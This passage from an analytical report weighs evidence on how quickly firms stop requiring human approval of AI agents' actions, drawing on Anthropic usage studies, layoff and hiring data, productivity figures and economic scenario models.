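If the handover is a deliberate choice, similar firms should make different choices depending on who leads or owns them. In *Managing with Style* (2003), the economists Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar followed executives who moved between American companies and found that they took their habits with them, such as how much they borrowed and how many companies they bought. Researchers could similarly check whether reviews end soon after a particular kind of executive arrives, though a board that already wants more automation may hire someone who will provide it. Studying firms whose chief executive died unexpectedly would avoid some of this problem.

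On the slow view, firms hand work to AI after they have paid to reorganize it, regardless of which new models AI laboratories release. Suppose two pump makers buy the same agent in the same month, but only one has spent two years writing down how its buyers choose suppliers. That firm should stop requiring human approval of the agent's decisions much sooner, and a better model shouldn't help the other firm catch up. If the time between buying an agent and dropping those approvals shrinks with each new model, AI is probably doing the preparation itself.

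| Explanation | Indicator | Possible source | Reading that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Delay between contested and sheltered firms in dropping the same review | The Census Bureau's survey of firms, matched with market shares | Monopolies and public bodies move as early as firms with many rivals |
| Capability thresholds | Share of actions without human approval, grouped by the cost of a mistake, before and after a model release | AI companies' usage records | The share rises steadily in every group, with no change after releases |
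| Deliberate choice | Differences in delegation between similar firms, before and after a change of leader or owner | Company filings and surveys of executives | Similar firms move together, whoever runs them |
| Slow diffusion | Time from buying an agent to dropping approvals, and spending on redesign in between | Surveys that ask about redesigned work, such as McKinsey's | Firms that spent nothing on redesign move as fast as those that did |

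More than one of these explanations can be right. If a new model makes a review unnecessary and competition then forces firms to drop it, reviews should decline in every industry after the model's release, but faster in more competitive ones.

### How far one observation should change a forecast

Suppose the prediction that half of large manufacturers will let AI place routine orders without approval by the end of 2027 has a 60% chance of coming true if the handover is fast and a 20% chance if it is slow. For someone who considers both equally likely, seeing the prediction come true raises the probability of a fast handover from 50% to (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.3 / 0.4 = 75%.

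If the prediction fails, the same method gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 for the fast handover and 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 for the slow one, so the probability of a fast handover falls to 33%. The result also depends on the starting probability, so someone who gave a fast handover only a 10% chance should move to 25% if the prediction comes true.

National productivity growth is a much weaker test. Growth of about 2% in a particular year might have a 30% chance if a fast handover has begun and a 35% chance if it hasn't. These are guesses, but any plausible pair of figures would be close together. On these numbers, a reader who started out thinking there was a 50% chance that a fast handover had begun should lower that only to 46%.

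A handover by a few firms can be hard to see in national productivity figures. Suppose firms with 1% of the country's workers hand over enough work in a year to raise their output per hour by half. National productivity rises by only 0.5%, which ordinary ups and downs can easily hide. Reorganizing firms can also look less productive at first, a pattern called the productivity J-curve, which makes the national test weaker still. In the firms' own records, though, the share of orders that a person approves might fall from nearly all to almost none. That share should also change before productivity does, because firms have to drop approvals before they can get faster.

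Readers also risk counting the same evidence twice, because most of the published data on how people supervise agents comes from Anthropic. Three independent observations as strong as the one about manufacturers would raise an explanation's probability from 50% to 96%, but three studies of the same company's customers may count for little more than one observation.

### How often people approve what agents do

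Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for writing and running software. By default it asks for permission before changing a file or running a command, but users can let it approve its own actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) measures how long the agent works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one stretch of work in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. It then fell somewhat, as the number of users doubled.

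Autonomy rose smoothly, even though Anthropic released new models during the period. Anthropic argues that if autonomy depended only on capability, it would have jumped with each release. This is reasonable evidence against a single threshold that all users cross together. But thousands of users with different tasks would have different thresholds, so overall autonomy could rise smoothly even if each user switched suddenly. Grouping actions by the harm a mistake could cause would help settle this. Anthropic already has AI score the risk of individual actions from 1 to 10, so it could probably publish such a breakdown.

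People who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times let it approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among those who had used it 750 times. The comparison covers only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so even the most experienced had used the tool for at most five months. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that people need time to learn what they can safely delegate, but it suggests that this part of the delay lasts only months. Some of the difference may arise because people who distrust the tool probably stop using it long before their 750th session.

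People who stop approving each step an AI takes may still be watching it. Experienced users interrupted Claude Code in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. The experienced users seem to have replaced approval of every step with general monitoring. A pump company might similarly stop reviewing orders but let a buyer watch them go out.

A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of actions by agents that other companies build on Anthropic's models, with 87% for the simplest tasks and 67% for complex ones. A complex task may take hundreds of steps, so checking each one takes more work, which could explain the lower share even if firms keep checks where mistakes do the most harm. Only 0.8% of actions appeared to be irreversible, and almost half were in software engineering. The figures therefore come mostly from work in which mistakes are easy to undo, where firms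 would be expected to drop checks early. Anthropic also can't see whether a person reviews an agent's work later, outside its systems.

High approval rates are also hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of the permission requests they see. They may be checking carefully and finding few problems, or clicking without reading. An employer could find out which by planting some bad requests among the real ones and counting how many the reviewer catches. If the reviewer misses nearly all of them, the agent is unsupervised in practice, even if the firm's records show a human approving its requests.

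Who makes the plans may be a better sign of the later stages. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do the work. In this report's terms, they had handed over much of the work but little of the management. If the 70% fell steadily over the next two years, that would be evidence of a shift toward AI management that a count of approvals would not show.

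People's real share is probably lower, because the study leaves out sessions where nobody gives instructions along the way. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its programming interface, which lets software call the model directly, followed automation patterns, compared with about 50% of use on its ordinary chat service. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that coding work was still moving from chat to these more automated arrangements.

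Most of these readings are at least eight months old and cover weaker models than firms can buy now. Anthropic concluded in February that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Such a wide gap counts against the view that firms hand over work as soon as AI can do it. We would expect that gap if the slow view were right or if the various brakes were at work.

### Anthropic's own employees

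More recent figures come from inside Anthropic. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by August the company's interactive agents worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Even employees in nontechnical jobs would need about half their working week to read everything their agents wrote.

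This directly measures how long agents wait for people, and it supports one premise of the competitive argument, that human review becomes the slowest step. If the agents never had to wait, the same sessions would take a fifth of the time. But *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent costs far less than an idle engineer, so long waits may put little pressure on the company to remove people.

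Anthropic is also a poor place to test the explanations against each other, because they all imply that it should be among the first to automate. It has strong rivals, early access to some of the best models, leaders who believe in AI, and staff who can reorganize their own work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that outside researchers have questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, since the company was expected to go public soon afterward.

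Differences between the company's departments are more useful, because the departments all have the same owners and rivals. *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, an article from the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻, reports that the need for performance engineers, who make software run faster, changed almost overnight in early 2026. By April, about a third of managers in machine learning and a fifth of those in software engineering had cut hiring because of AI. A sudden change in one specialty and a slower one elsewhere fits the capability-threshold explanation better than explanations based on competition or choice. However, the evidence for the sudden change is one employee's recollection, and performance engineers may have found it easier to reorganize.

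### Layoffs and hiring

Challenger, Gray & Christmas tracks the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. Employers blamed AI for 54,836 cuts in 2025, or about 4.5% of the total. In March 2026 they blamed it for 15,341, a quarter of that month's cuts. Either firms had begun to replace people much faster, or executives had become much more willing to cite AI as the reason.

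Employers have an incentive to exaggerate AI's role in layoffs, because investors may reward cuts attributed to better software and punish cuts attributed to overhiring. The consultancy Oxford Economics suggested in January 2026 that some firms were presenting ordinary layoffs as AI-driven. Since March 2025, New York State has asked employers who file legal notice of mass layoffs whether automation contributed. Bloomberg reported early in 2026 that none of about 160 employers had said yes. They may have had their own reasons to avoid that answer, but the contrast with companies' public announcements suggests that announcements are an unreliable measure of AI's role.

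The pump company could also hand over its purchasing without laying off anyone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) found few layoffs but less hiring in interviews at 58 American companies that use Claude. According to *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026), two thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, while only two described eliminating someone's job. Most of these reductions were new jobs that growing firms decided they could do without, and roughly a third were posts left empty after someone resigned. One company cut its planned hiring of reviewers by more than 90% after an agent began to check documents against the company's approval rules.

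Counts of layoffs would therefore miss most of what was happening at these companies and make the handover look slower than it is. If a company loses 15% of its staff each year and replaces none of them, it needs more than four years to shrink by half, even if AI could take over half the work tomorrow.

The interviews can't show how common this is, because the researchers chose companies for their range, from hedge funds to trucking firms, and not to represent the economy (Faisal 2026, *AI Isn't Firing People Yet*). All the companies were also customers of the company that interviewed them. The interviews do give some support to the slow view, because the companies said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing jobs around AI. To test that view, the researchers would have to find out how long the reorganization took and whether it went faster with newer models.

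Payroll records cover far more people. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) cites Stanford researchers who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to other workers. Other economists dispute how much of this decline AI caused. Even if AI caused all of it, the decline would be evidence about which jobs go first but would not tell the explanations apart, because firms might stop hiring juniors for any of the reasons in the table.

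### Productivity, pay and AI revenue

The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Growth should have been higher if AI had already taken over a large share of the country's work, so the figure is good evidence that a fast handover hasn't yet reached most of the economy. It is weak evidence about whether one will by 2030.

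Workers' falling share of national income is weak evidence that firms are handing their operations to AI. In December, the International Business Times reported that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter, and that 2026 could be the first year below half since records began in 1929. A handover would lower this share, since firms would pay for computing instead of wages. But the share had been falling for decades before companies could buy a language model, and the drop from just above half to just below it is small.

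AI companies' revenue has changed much more. Fortune reported from a securities filing that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Its quarterly growth slowed to 47%, from 144% the quarter before. Revenue on this scale is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms barely use AI. But it isn't evidence of which stage of delegation firms have reached, because a pump company pays the same for 1,000 drafted orders whether its buyers review each one or send them all unread.

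### Three attempts to connect assumptions to outcomes

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, makes the weakness of national data especially clear. It models the American economy up to 2030. Users choose how many tasks AI can affect, how widely firms use it for them, how much it raises productivity, and how often it replaces a worker instead of helping one. The model calculates growth, wages and unemployment from these choices. The paper gives three sets of assumptions without assigning probabilities to them.

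| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all tasks that AI can affect by 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work for which firms use it | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all tasks done with AI, mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| The same, mid-2027 | 1.9% | 2.8% | 4.5% |
| The same, mid-2028 | 2.6% | 5.3% | 12% |
| The same, start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Economic growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
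| Workers' share of income in 2030 | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The figures for mid-2027 and mid-2028 follow from the S-shaped curves that Korinek and colleagues assume for AI's abilities and use. All three scenarios start from the same point in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027. Productivity in the third quarter of 2026 therefore can't favor one over another. As the authors point out, the small effects so far are compatible both with a modest change and with the very beginning of an extreme one. (Their share of income going to workers starts at 60%, well above the 49.6% in the official figures for pay and benefits, because the two measures differ.)

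Even the extreme scenario is far slower than *AI 2027*, in which AI runs most of the economy by about 2029. In the extreme scenario, 70% of tasks are still done without AI in 2030, partly because the model doesn't include rapid progress in robotics. The model also assumes a rate of adoption without explaining it, so it can show the effects of a fast handover but not the causes. It would give the same result whether firms used AI for 60% of the work it can affect because rivals forced them to or because executives liked it.

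In an August 2026 survey of 10,980 American adults, about 19% thought AI could already run a small online business as well as a skilled professional, and 52% thought it would be able to by 2030. The median answers produce something close to the substantial scenario. The answers are a useful measure of how people might vote or plan their careers, but most respondents have no special knowledge of how firms adopt technology.

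Tawil, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, sorts experts' opinions into three camps. The "alarmed" expect AI to replace much office work within about a decade, the "patient" expect change to take several decades, and the "excited" expect AI to create more work for people than it removes. The excited view is compatible with either timescale, because firms could hand over their present operations within five years while people found new jobs elsewhere. Total employment can therefore be a misleading measure of how much work firms have delegated to AI.

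The patient view combines several claims, and recent evidence has affected them differently. Tawil describes gaps in what AI can do, how reliably it does it, and how quickly organizations adopt it. As evidence of the first gap, he cites AI's low scores on the Remote Labor Index in March 2026. Those scores have since risen steeply, which greatly weakens his claim about what AI can do but doesn't directly show how long a company takes to rearrange its departments. Even in March, the results depended heavily on the choice of test. That month, OpenAI released a model whose work experts rated as equal to or better than a professional's on 83% of a set of office tasks.

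In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists to suppose that AI would outperform people at most mental work and many physical jobs by 2030. The economists' median forecast was economic growth of about 3.5% a year in the late 2040s. They expected the share of adults who work or want to work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050.

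Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth of more than 15% a year by 2030, even though its AI can affect only half of all tasks. The economists in the survey imagined more capable AI and expected far less growth, even two decades later. So the disagreement can't be mainly about how good AI will become. Records of how soon firms stop approving their agents' work, and of what happens to their output afterward, could resolve it, but higher scores on AI tests won't.
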